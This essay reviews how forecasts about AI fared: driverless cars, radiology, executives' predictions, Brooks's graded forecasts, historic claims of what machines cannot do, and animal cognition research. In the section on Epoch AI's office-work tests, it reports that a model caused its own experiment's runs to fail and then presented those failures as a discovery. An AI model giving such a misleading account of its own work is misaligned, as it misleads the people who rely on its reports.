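Waymo's driverless cars still need human help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights across much of the city. The cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, a backlog of requests built up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays casual workers about $20 a time for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

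Brooks writes that the cars are believed to need remote help every few miles. Official figures from California suggest that they need it less often. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. That is about one every 200 miles, or four per hundred rides, though the count may leave out help given to a car that kept moving. The cars drove almost half of their miles without a passenger, which makes each paid ride more expensive to provide.

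Regulators have also slowed the technology down. Waymo says its cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. But on 11 November 2026 California banned its driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into an active construction zone and one had tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect such cars to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. A forecast that the public would accept driverless cars once they drove as well as people would therefore have been too early.

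A single accident can also close a company. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first to run a regular driverless taxi service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors suspended the service that year and shut it down in December 2024.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would interpret medical scans better than radiologists within five years.

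AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17.3 per cent. Researchers at the Neiman Health Policy Institute expect the supply to grow by about another quarter by 2055 and the present shortage to persist. The count begins two years before Hinton advised people not to enter the profession, so it doesn't measure growth since then, but his advice is hard to reconcile with a lasting shortage.

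Hinton forecast how accurately software would read scans, and from that he drew a conclusion about jobs. AI Forecast Ledger tests only the conclusion, since it would have counted him as right if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. We can't tell from the number of radiologists whether software reads scans better than doctors do. Even if it had become better at every scan by 2021, hospitals might have wanted as many radiologists as before, because cheaper readings can lead doctors to order more scans, and because someone has to discuss the results with colleagues and take responsibility for them. Hinton's advice was bad whatever the software could do, because a student who followed it would have stayed out of a field that is short of people.

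### What company leaders said about 2025

AI Forecast Ledger also marks three forecasts by heads of technology companies, all due by the end of 2025, as missed. Each verdict depends on how one interprets a vague phrase in the forecast.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code. Whether he was right depends on whose code is counted. A company that builds AI models could pass 90 per cent years before banks and government departments do, so the forecast might be right about Anthropic but badly wrong about the world. Most people would take the number, without any qualification, to mean all code, and on that reading the natural verdict is that the forecast missed.

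Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would "join the workforce" in 2025. This forecast was easy to meet if it meant only that some company would give an agent real work, but far more ambitious if it meant that an agent would hold down a job as an employee does. Altman's phrase suggests the second meaning, and by that standard it is reasonable to say the forecast missed, but he could still claim success under the first.

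Elon Musk predicted that AI would increasingly likely be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI could already beat everyone at chess and Go, so the prediction is interesting only if "smarter" covers most of what people do with their minds. On that reading it did not come true, but grading it simply as right or wrong ignores that Musk had not called it certain.

The site's only success among five settled forecasts is a bet by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The official cutoff for gold that year was 35 points out of 42, and Google DeepMind's system scored exactly 35. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so one success in five isn't a base rate, but it is notable that the successful forecast was the one about a test.

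Todd's rule of thumb is that company leaders' forecasts can take up to three times as long as promised. In December 2024 Musk gave a forecast for the end of 2025. Under the rule, it has until December 2027, so the rule can't yet be tested on it. The rule fails for driverless cars. A promise made in 2017 for 2018 would have had until 2020, but on the strict reading even the earliest promises were still unmet in 2026. Todd was looking at 18 months of progress in AI models, which a company can release to millions of people as soon as they work. "Months late" seems about right for that kind of forecast, but it would be a poor guide to when a machine will do a job on public roads.

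### A cautious forecaster's record

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with specific dates about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Many readers thought he was very pessimistic. Eight years later, Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and that overall he had been "a little too optimistic".

Most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the technology comes sooner, and counts as correct even if it comes decades late or never, so cautious dates are more likely to be scored as correct. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent. He was right by his rule, but anyone who had used 2027 as an estimate would have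 been badly misled, as he acknowledges.

| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | Earliest date | What happened | Where he erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 | Large language models, in 2023 | Date right, though he did not foresee which technology |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up point in part of a big US city | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote helpers | About eight years too cautious, unless the helpers rule it out |
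| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities by October 2026 | Very probably right |
| Laboratory robot that takes a parcel from a van to inside the front door | 2025 | No demonstration by mid-2026 | Right by his rule, but too hopeful |
| Laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent with long-term context | 2023 | Not achieved by January 2026, in his view | Too hopeful, by his own account |

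The disputed row is about San Francisco. Brooks admits that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" what he had described, and that it came eight years earlier than he predicted. He declines to call himself wrong, because in 2018 everyone was promising cars that needed no human help. He also complains that the cars choose where to pick him up and seldom drop him at his door. These are fair points about the service's cost and convenience. But people in San Francisco can order a taxi with nobody in it that drives itself for nearly the whole journey, so his prediction was surely too cautious.

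Brooks was less strict about his prediction for 50 cities. In his mid-2026 regrade, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counts remotely assisted taxis and still expects to be right. He reasoned that Waymo would end 2026 in ten cities and could not reach 50 within another year. Waymo has since grown faster than he assumed, but it lists only 15 more American cities as coming next, which would bring it to 30.

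He may have dismissed Tesla too early. In January 2026 he wrote that its robotaxis were "not on a path to becoming a real service", and in the mid-year regrade he said they all had a human driver on board or in a car behind. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the Austin cars appeared to be operating on their own. Tesla announced in early September that its fleet had passed a million miles without a supervisor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). That is still less than 0.5 per cent of Waymo's total.

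His caution has held up best for robots that work close to people. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. In mid-2026 he knew of no machine that could reliably help with even one of these. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he knows how much trouble stairs and cluttered floors can cause.

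Brooks thinks forecasters go wrong by assuming that research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy all move at the same speed. His forecasting record supports this to some extent. He expected a new idea in AI within years and robots in people's homes within decades, and events have so far followed roughly that order.

### Jobs and output

Forecasts about the whole economy have been more accurate than those about particular jobs. Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and that there had been none as of October 2026. But national employment can hold steady while companies stop hiring beginners in a few occupations.

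People are using AI at work slightly more than forecasters expected. Most of the forecasts that Todd compares were that 4 per cent of work tasks would be done with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Unsurprisingly, this has not moved GDP much. If AI saved a quarter of the time on each of those tasks, and they were of average length, it would free about 1.4 per cent of working time, some of which would go on checking the results.

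Ajeya Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence that in the AI Digest survey for 2025 she overestimated AI's progress on almost every benchmark but, like the typical respondent, expected little more than half the revenue that the leading companies earned. She calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical value. For December 2026 she forecast combined revenue at a yearly rate of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached that by July. Todd forecast $225 billion for the end of the year, which may turn out to be an overcorrection.

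### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation for the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. They argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable it becomes, though they accept that it is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

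Waymo's recent history gives this view some support. The company has to win permission from state regulators, buy cars, train police and firefighters to deal with them, and persuade nervous passengers, and a better model helps with only some of these tasks. The earlier history of driverless cars supports it much less, and shows that a technology can be late for reasons other than slow institutions. Most of the executives' deadlines passed because the cars could not yet drive well enough, and Brooks says the problem proved much harder than everyone had believed. Waymo's trouble with construction zones, which got it banned from freeways, is also a failure of capability.

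Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a similar position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that they don't account for how large the changes from superintelligent AI could be. It also suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may well be so but doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

Revenue is a stronger objection. Waymo was earning about $350 million a year at the start of 2026, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot, and no regulator has to approve each new city. Institutions evidently hold back some uses of AI far more than others. Still, the $100 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July is well under 1 per cent of American output, and a company can pay for many subscriptions without reorganising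 how it works.

The other objection is that AI might take over AI research. An AI company that automates its own laboratory is using its own product, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals, courts or transport departments to adapt. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Kapoor and his co-authors take the possibility seriously but don't assume that it would lead to superintelligence.

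Faster research would remove some of these obstacles. It could produce cars that understand construction zones and rarely call for help. But California's regulators would still want to see them drive safely before letting them back on the freeway, and collecting that evidence takes time however clever the designer is. The two sides should therefore expect different things to happen to revenue next. If organisations set the pace, revenue growth should slow once companies have given AI the tasks it can do without changing the rest of the business.

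## What has been called impossible for machines, and how have those claims fared?

Executives promised driverless cars sooner than they arrived, while other people have said that no machine would ever have a particular ability. A claim like that has no deadline, so the only way to score it is to turn it into a test of behaviour and check whether a machine has passed. Claims about what goes on inside a machine, rather than what it does, can't be scored this way.

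### Conversation and general reason

In his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, the philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and gave two ways to tell them apart from us. First, he argued, the machines could never arrange words to respond to the meaning of whatever was said to them, as even the dullest person can. Second, they might do some things better than people but would fail at others, because a machine needs a special part for each kind of action, while reason works in any situation. He thought it "morally impossible", which in his day meant impossible for all practical purposes, for one machine to have enough parts to cope with everything in life.

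Machines can now hold a conversation. In games that Jones and Bergen ran in 2025, GPT-4.5 passed as the human 73 per cent of the time, but only when instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that role it passed 36 per cent of the time, above Turing's mark of 30 per cent but well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The typical game was short, with eight messages in about four minutes, and most interrogators made small talk. The few who said something bizarre, or tried known tricks for making a chatbot ignore its instructions, identified the human correctly more often.

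A longer test with trained interrogators could therefore go differently. But Descartes required only that a machine reply sensibly, not that it pass for a human. By that standard, ChatGPT arguably refuted him when it came out in 2022.

His argument about special parts has also failed, since one language model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a contract, but his prediction that machines would be excellent at some things and fail at others has proved much more accurate.

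### Originality and poetry

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She was describing one design and trying to discourage exaggerated ideas about it, though people often quote her as if she were judging all computers. She warned that people tend to overrate a new subject at first and then, in reaction, to undervalue it, which is much of the idea behind Gartner's hype cycle, introduced about 150 years later.

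Turing thought Lovelace simply had no evidence that a machine like the Analytical Engine could think for itself. He also pointed out that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that originated something.

Lovelace added that the Engine could not anticipate mathematical truths, a claim we can test by asking whether a machine can establish one that nobody knew. On a generous reading, the 1996 computer proof of Robbins's conjecture passes this test. A stricter judge might say that no machine passed until 2026, when AI settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

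In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that nobody could agree that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Writing a sonnet is a test of behaviour, and by 2023 anyone could get a passable one from a chatbot in seconds. But nobody can tell from the page whether a sonnet was written because of an emotion.

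Turing suggested questioning the machine about its poem, as an examiner does to find out whether a student understands something or has only memorized it. If a line compared somebody to a summer's day, the examiner might ask whether "a spring day" would do as well. A good answer is that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine could object that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep giving such answers, but many people still dismiss chatbots, which can now do so.

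### The disabilities that Turing collected

Turing also listed 16 things that critics said no machine would ever do. He didn't believe the claims and noted that people usually offered no support for them. The table sorts the claims by how they stand in late 2026. The sorting is a matter of judgement, especially in the second row.

| Position in late 2026 | Supposed disabilities |
|---|---|
| Machines do it | Make mistakes; learn from experience; use words properly; do something really new; be the subject of its own thought; make someone fall in love with it |
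| Depends on the judge | Be kind, resourceful, beautiful or friendly; have initiative; have a sense of humour; tell right from wrong |
| Not yet matched | Have as much diversity of behaviour as a person |
| Concerns feelings | Fall in love; enjoy strawberries and cream |

The first row includes being the subject of one's own thought only in Turing's modest sense, in which a machine helps to write its own programs or predicts the effect of changing its own structure. Turing was too quick to dismiss the complaint that machines cannot behave in very diverse ways, which he took to mean that they have too little storage. Computers now have far more storage than he imagined, but their behaviour is still less varied than a person's.

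The claim that machines cannot make mistakes sounds odd now that chatbots are notorious for them. Turing took it to mean that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its accuracy in arithmetic, and he replied that a well-programmed machine would make mistakes on purpose. Jones and Bergen found 75 years later that a model similarly has to pretend not to know things to pass. Interrogators were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI should know.

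Turing thought the critics were generalising from the machines they had seen. Those were ugly, did one job each and were useless for anything slightly different, so people concluded that all machines were like that. In forecasting terms, the critics' reference class contained no computers. Turing compared the critics to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

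### Driving, common sense and explanation

Later claims were usually more careful. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers would struggle with, because it was hard to imagine finding the rules a driver follows. This view was reasonable at the time, since the best vehicle in an American military contest for driverless cars in March 2004 had covered less than eight miles of desert.

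Three years later, cars in another of the agency's contests turned across moving traffic on a closed course. In 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. Its cars rely heavily on patterns learned from data, so Levy and Murnane may have been right that nobody could write out all the rules, much as Dreyfus had been right about the programs of the 1960s.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines' common sense with sentences based on an example by Terry Winograd. In Winograd's example, city councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councillors, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know something about councillors and demonstrators to tell which is meant. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Levesque hoped that statistical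 shortcuts would not work on these sentences, but by 2019 several language models had scored above 90 per cent, close to the human score.

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, argued in the *New York Times* that programs such as ChatGPT could describe and predict but not explain, because explaining means saying what could and could not be the case. When the essay appeared, ChatGPT could already pass an obvious test of this by saying why a dropped apple falls and what it would do without gravity. The claim was therefore already false if it was about behaviour, but such answers cannot refute it if it meant that the program recites explanations without understanding them.

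Chomsky and his co-authors did make one prediction in the essay that researchers could test properly. They said that languages no human could learn are as easy for these programs to learn as real ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, on artificial languages with unnatural rules, such as scrambled word order. The model learned them less well than English. One small model doesn't settle the question, but the result went against the essay's most specific claim.

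### Forecasting world events

On 31 July 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in a post called "Language Models Still Can't Forecast" that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew this view about a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026).

De Neufville thought language models were poor at producing new insights until they succeeded with open mathematical problems. He had also overrated the importance of judgement. He now thinks that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, an AI agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

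De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake in the answer, but results from Metaculus contests support what he said on both dates. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap could easily be chance. De Neufville was right in 2025 about the models of the time. The best human forecasters may still be ahead of the bots, since professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together.

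The table gives the lag between each claim and the first machine to pass the matching test.

| Claim or test | Date | Test of behaviour | Met | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes: conversation | 1637 | Passes as human in a five-minute chat | 2025 | 388 |
| Descartes: general reason | 1637 | Does as well as people in every kind of situation | Not by late 2026 | At least 389 |
| Lovelace: originating nothing | 1843 | Establishes an unknown mathematical truth | 1996, or 2026 on a strict reading | 153 or 183 |
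| Jefferson: sonnets | 1949 | Writes a passable sonnet | By 2023 | At most 74 |
| Critics in Turing's list: using words properly | 1950 | Writes clear, correct prose on request | By 2023 | At most 73 |
| Levy and Murnane: driving in traffic | 2004 | Turns across oncoming traffic | 2007 on a closed course, 2020 in a public taxi service | 3 or 16 |
| Levesque: common sense | 2011 | Scores over 90% on Winograd's type of sentence | 2019 | 8 |
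| Chomsky and co-authors: explanation | 2023 | Explains why an apple falls and what would happen otherwise | Already met | 0 |
| De Neufville: forecasting | 2025 | Matches a team of top forecasters | 2026 | About 1 |

The shrinking lags, from centuries to a year or less, are not good evidence that claims of this kind now fail faster. A claim made in 2023 can't have failed after more than three years, so any recent claim in the "met" column must have a short lag. Most of the tests were also met between 2019 and 2026, largely by language models, so for the older claims the lag mainly measures their age.

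Not all of these people said "never", either. Descartes and the critics in Turing's list did, and Chomsky and his co-authors came close. But Lovelace described one machine, Levy and Murnane called something hard to imagine, Levesque proposed a test, and de Neufville said "still", which limits the claim to the present.

### What machines still can't do

The claim that machines cannot have general reason is the oldest in the table and the only one that has not been refuted. Several recent tests of ordinary office work suggest why. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and marked the results by the standard it expects of its staff (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

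*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and that none of the work was good enough to use without changes. The models were better at well-defined jobs such as coding than at jobs that needed judgement. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

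Newer models also fell short in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard, not even the two that top Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

"None" partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that job. If a test excludes every task machines can do, they will always fail it. Such a test is still useful for identifying the tasks that remain, but it can't show how much of Epoch AI's work a machine could take over.

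The Remote Labor Index has less of this problem because it measures the share of jobs that AI completes. It uses real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent by July 2026, while Import AI (2026) gives 16.1 per cent. That is more than six times the best rate at launch, but the model still failed on about five projects in six.

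In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Claude model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. This resembles Descartes's claim that machines might match or surpass people at some things but would fail at others. Mollick's definition also leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, where machines are further behind.

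Even in forecasting, AI is probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, according to researchers cited in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). These questions ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Machines and people have made the same mistake about progress in AI itself. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the best forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

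### Understanding and insight

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rule book to answer questions written in Chinese. The answers could be as good as a native speaker's, but the person would not understand them. Critics mostly reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand. Searle's argument makes no prediction about what machines will do. It already assumes answers as good as a native speaker's, so a better chatbot would not settle the dispute.

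Jefferson's demand that a machine feel emotions is similar. Turing objected that, taken to the extreme, it would mean the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By that standard nobody could know that other people think either, and he observed that we normally settle the matter by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". His objection is a good reason not to demand certainty, but it isn't evidence that a particular machine feels anything, because other people resemble us in many ways that a computer doesn't.

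The physicist Roger Penrose went further than Searle, which left his claim more open to refutation. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a later book, he started from Gödel's theorem of 1931, which shows that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of formal rules can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that some of these statements are true, so their insight can't come from following such rules. He concluded that no computer could even simulate what the brain does when it understands something. If he is right, there should be mathematics that people can do and machines cannot.

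That prediction looks much weaker after the proofs of 2026. If mathematical insight were beyond computation, we would expect machines to fail first at the problems that need the most insight. The proofs do not refute Penrose's strict claim, because a proof that a computer can check line by line follows rules, while his argument concerns truths that a given set of rules cannot prove. But nobody has shown that people can reliably recognise all such truths.

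Turing had made this reply in 1950, writing that critics had proved each machine has limits but had only asserted that the human mind has none. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, since a cleverer one might answer it.

### The AI effect

People who accept that a machine has passed a test often decide that the test didn't require intelligence after all. This is called the AI effect. The usual summary is the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Turing had noticed an early form of it. He wrote that describing how a machine might do something supposedly impossible made little impression, because people thought any mechanical method must be "really rather base".

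One explanation is that people raise the standard for intelligence once machines meet it, to protect their self-esteem. Turing thought most people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals feel this most strongly because they value thinking more than others do. He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The reaction to ChatGPT in 2023 showed that this forecast had failed.

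The other explanation is that people learn the test was poor. Suppose a critic believes that a machine with common sense would certainly pass some test, while one without it would pass only one time in a hundred. If both kinds of machine seemed equally likely beforehand, a pass makes it 99 per cent likely that the machine has common sense. Now suppose the critic learns that machines without common sense pass half the time. The same result then makes it only 67 per cent likely, so the critic is right to be less impressed.

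This happened with Winograd's sentences. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built a much larger collection, called WinoGrande, and filtered out sentences that contained statistical clues to the answer. The best model scored 79 per cent on it, against 94 for people, although the same kind of model scored 90 on the original set. So critics who said the first test had been too easy had evidence, and hadn't changed their minds just because a machine had won. Hofstadter had learned a similar lesson from chess.

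When a machine passes a test, critics probably sometimes learn from it and sometimes dismiss the result, and the same person may do both. Critics are learning something if they name the next test in advance and accept the result. But a critic who finds a reason to reject every test after a machine passes it should admit that the claim was never about behaviour.

### Why refuted claims don't prove a bias

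Claims about what machines can't do get onto lists of famous blunders because they turned out to be wrong. Turing's list of things people said machines would never do is a fairer sample, since he drew it up before anyone knew the outcomes. Machines have clearly managed six of the 16, but the other ten are unmet, disputed or impossible to test. The list still isn't random, because Turing chose objections he wanted to answer.

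Some claims about what machines can't do are correct and will stay so. Turing proved that for any machine, there are questions about how other machines will behave that it will get wrong or never answer. Nobody has shown that people can answer all such questions either, so the proof doesn't set humans apart from machines.

A mistaken claim of impossibility doesn't by itself show bias. Lovelace knew of no machine that could originate anything, and if she had extended her verdict to every future machine, we could learn little from a counterexample more than 150 years later about how well she had judged the evidence. To show bias, a researcher would need to collect claims about a definite period, along with how confident people were in them, and count the ones that held up. Someone who told Herbert Simon in 1960 that no machine would do every kind of human work within twenty years would have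 been right, but nobody collects such remarks.

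## How have claims that only humans can do something fared against research on animals?

People denied that animals had certain abilities long before they said the same of machines, and Descartes meant his two tests to separate humans from both. Much of the modern argument starts from *The Descent of Man* (1871), in which Charles Darwin concluded that the mental difference between people and other advanced animals is "certainly one of degree and not of kind".

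Darwin thought the difference between human and animal minds was large. He imagined an ape admitting that it could plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but that it had never thought of shaping a stone into a tool, and that mathematics and thoughts of God were beyond it. In his view, humans can be the only species that does certain things, as long as other animals have weaker forms of the abilities behind them. That is hard to test as a whole, so researchers have mostly tested one ability at a time.

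### Making tools

In 1875 Colonel Lane Fox, president of the Anthropological Institute in London, asked who had ever seen an animal construct a tool and use it. He called the idea of man as the tool-making animal "unassailable" (Wallauer, 2019, *How Jane Changed Science Forever*). Fossil researchers later had a practical reason to favor this definition, because stone tools survive, while a skull reveals little about whether its owner could speak.

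The palaeontologist Kenneth Oakley, the best-known advocate of "man the tool-maker", worded his claim more carefully than Lane Fox. In *Man the Skilled Tool-maker* (1969), he quotes his 1951 statement that chimpanzees were the only apes reliably reported to make tools, "and then only in captivity". The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had watched captive chimpanzees make tools and inferred that they needed to see the reward first.

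On 6 November 1960, at Gombe in what is now Tanzania, Jane Goodall saw a wild chimpanzee push a piece of straw into a termite mound, draw it out covered in insects and eat them. She also found that chimpanzees trimmed blades of grass for this purpose, sometimes before any termite nest was in sight, so Köhler had been wrong too. Her patron, Louis Leakey, cabled back that "now we must redefine 'tool,' redefine 'man'" or else accept chimpanzees as human (quoted in Zimmer 2010).

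Oakley instead described the difference between humans and chimpanzees as one of degree rather than kind. He now called chimpanzees "incipient tool-makers" and pointed out that tools are central to human life and rare in theirs. This fitted the evidence, but the definition lost the clear boundary that had made it useful for classifying fossils.

The anthropologist Daniel Segal, whose argument Pitzer College (2018) summarises, denies that scientists generally accepted toolmaking as part of the definition of man before Goodall. The idea had at least been seriously proposed, since the anatomist Wilfrid Le Gros Clark suggested speech and toolmaking as the criterion of humanity in 1949. Segal also argues that people invent the purposes of their tools as well as the tools. A fork does little that fingers can't, but it lets people eat in what they consider a proper manner, whereas a chimpanzee uses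 a straw only to get food.

CARTA's *Tool Manufacture and Use* suggests two differences that are easier to check: people use tools to make other tools, and chimpanzees combine only a few parts. The first has an exception. In the early 1990s, researchers taught Kanzi, a captive bonobo, to strike sharp flakes from one stone with another, which is roughly what Darwin had imagined an ape admitting it could not do.

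### Remembering and planning

The psychologist Endel Tulving held that only humans have episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis extended the claim to "mental time travel", which includes imagining the future.

In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested this with scrub jays, birds that hide food and return for it later. The jays hid peanuts and wax worms, and they prefer the worms when the worms are fresh. According to *Time in mind*, birds that had learned that worms rot looked for worms after four hours but for peanuts after 124 hours. A second group, which had only found fresh worms, looked for worms after both delays. The researchers removed all the food before each search so the birds couldn't smell it. The delays differed by exactly five days, so both searches took place at the same time of day. The jays must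 have remembered what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago.

That meets Tulving's original definition, which concerned information about dated events. But in the 1980s, well before the jay experiment, he had added that the person must consciously relive the event. Clayton and Dickinson therefore called their result "episodic-like" memory. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* explains that nobody can tell whether jays consciously relive events, because the evidence for conscious recall in people comes from what they say, and researchers have no agreed sign of consciousness that works without language.

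Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, reported the same behaviour in older unpublished data, though Clayton also worked on the original study. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards* shows that our closest relatives can do worse than jays on this kind of test, perhaps because jays depend on food they have hidden and chimpanzees don't. Corballis, in *Language, Memory, and Mental Time Travel*, abandoned his own claim that mental time travel is unique to humans, partly because of studies of apes, rats, voles, ravens, jays and cuttlefish.

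Whether animals can plan for the future is more disputed. In the "spoon test", an animal has to pick out a tool now for a task it will meet later. Apes and members of the crow family have passed, but they may choose an object they have come to value, without imagining its use. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* reports that crows succeeded, but also that two decades of research had produced no consensus. In another experiment, scrub jays stored food in places where they expected to get no breakfast. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that Canada jays did not do the same, so the skill may not be common to all jays.

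### Understanding false beliefs

A child who understands false beliefs knows that someone who didn't see a toy being moved will look for it in the old place. According to *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar 2017), most researchers thought until 2016 that no other animal could do this. That year Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched films. In one film, a man saw someone in an ape costume hide in a haystack. While the man was indoors, the costumed figure ran away. When he came back, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he had last seen the figure, as if they expected him to search there.

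Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, found supporting evidence by giving apes the chance to help a person who was trying to open a box. The apes behaved differently depending on whether the person knew where an object was.

An ape could pass both tests without any idea of beliefs if it had learned that people look for things where they last saw them. A 2019 experiment by Fumihiro Kano, Krupenye and others makes that less likely. The apes first handled a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some had a solid barrier, while others had one they could see through up close. Only those with the solid barrier tended to expect an actor behind it to be mistaken. The apes seem to have used their own experience to work out what the actor could see.

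Even on a generous reading, apes have passed only the version of the test designed for infants. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the classic version, in which a child has to say or point to where a doll will look. Psychologists still argue about what the infant version measures in infants.

### Combining calls

In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported in *Science* that wild bonobos combine calls so that one changes the meaning of the other. The English phrase "good cook" works this way, since a good cook need not be a good person, whereas a "tall cook" is just someone who is tall and cooks. The researchers recorded up to 336 features of the situation for each of 735 calls or pairs of calls from 30 bonobos. They placed the calls on a statistical map, where calls made in similar situations lie close together. When a pair lay far from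 the position expected from its parts, they took this as a sign of a new meaning.

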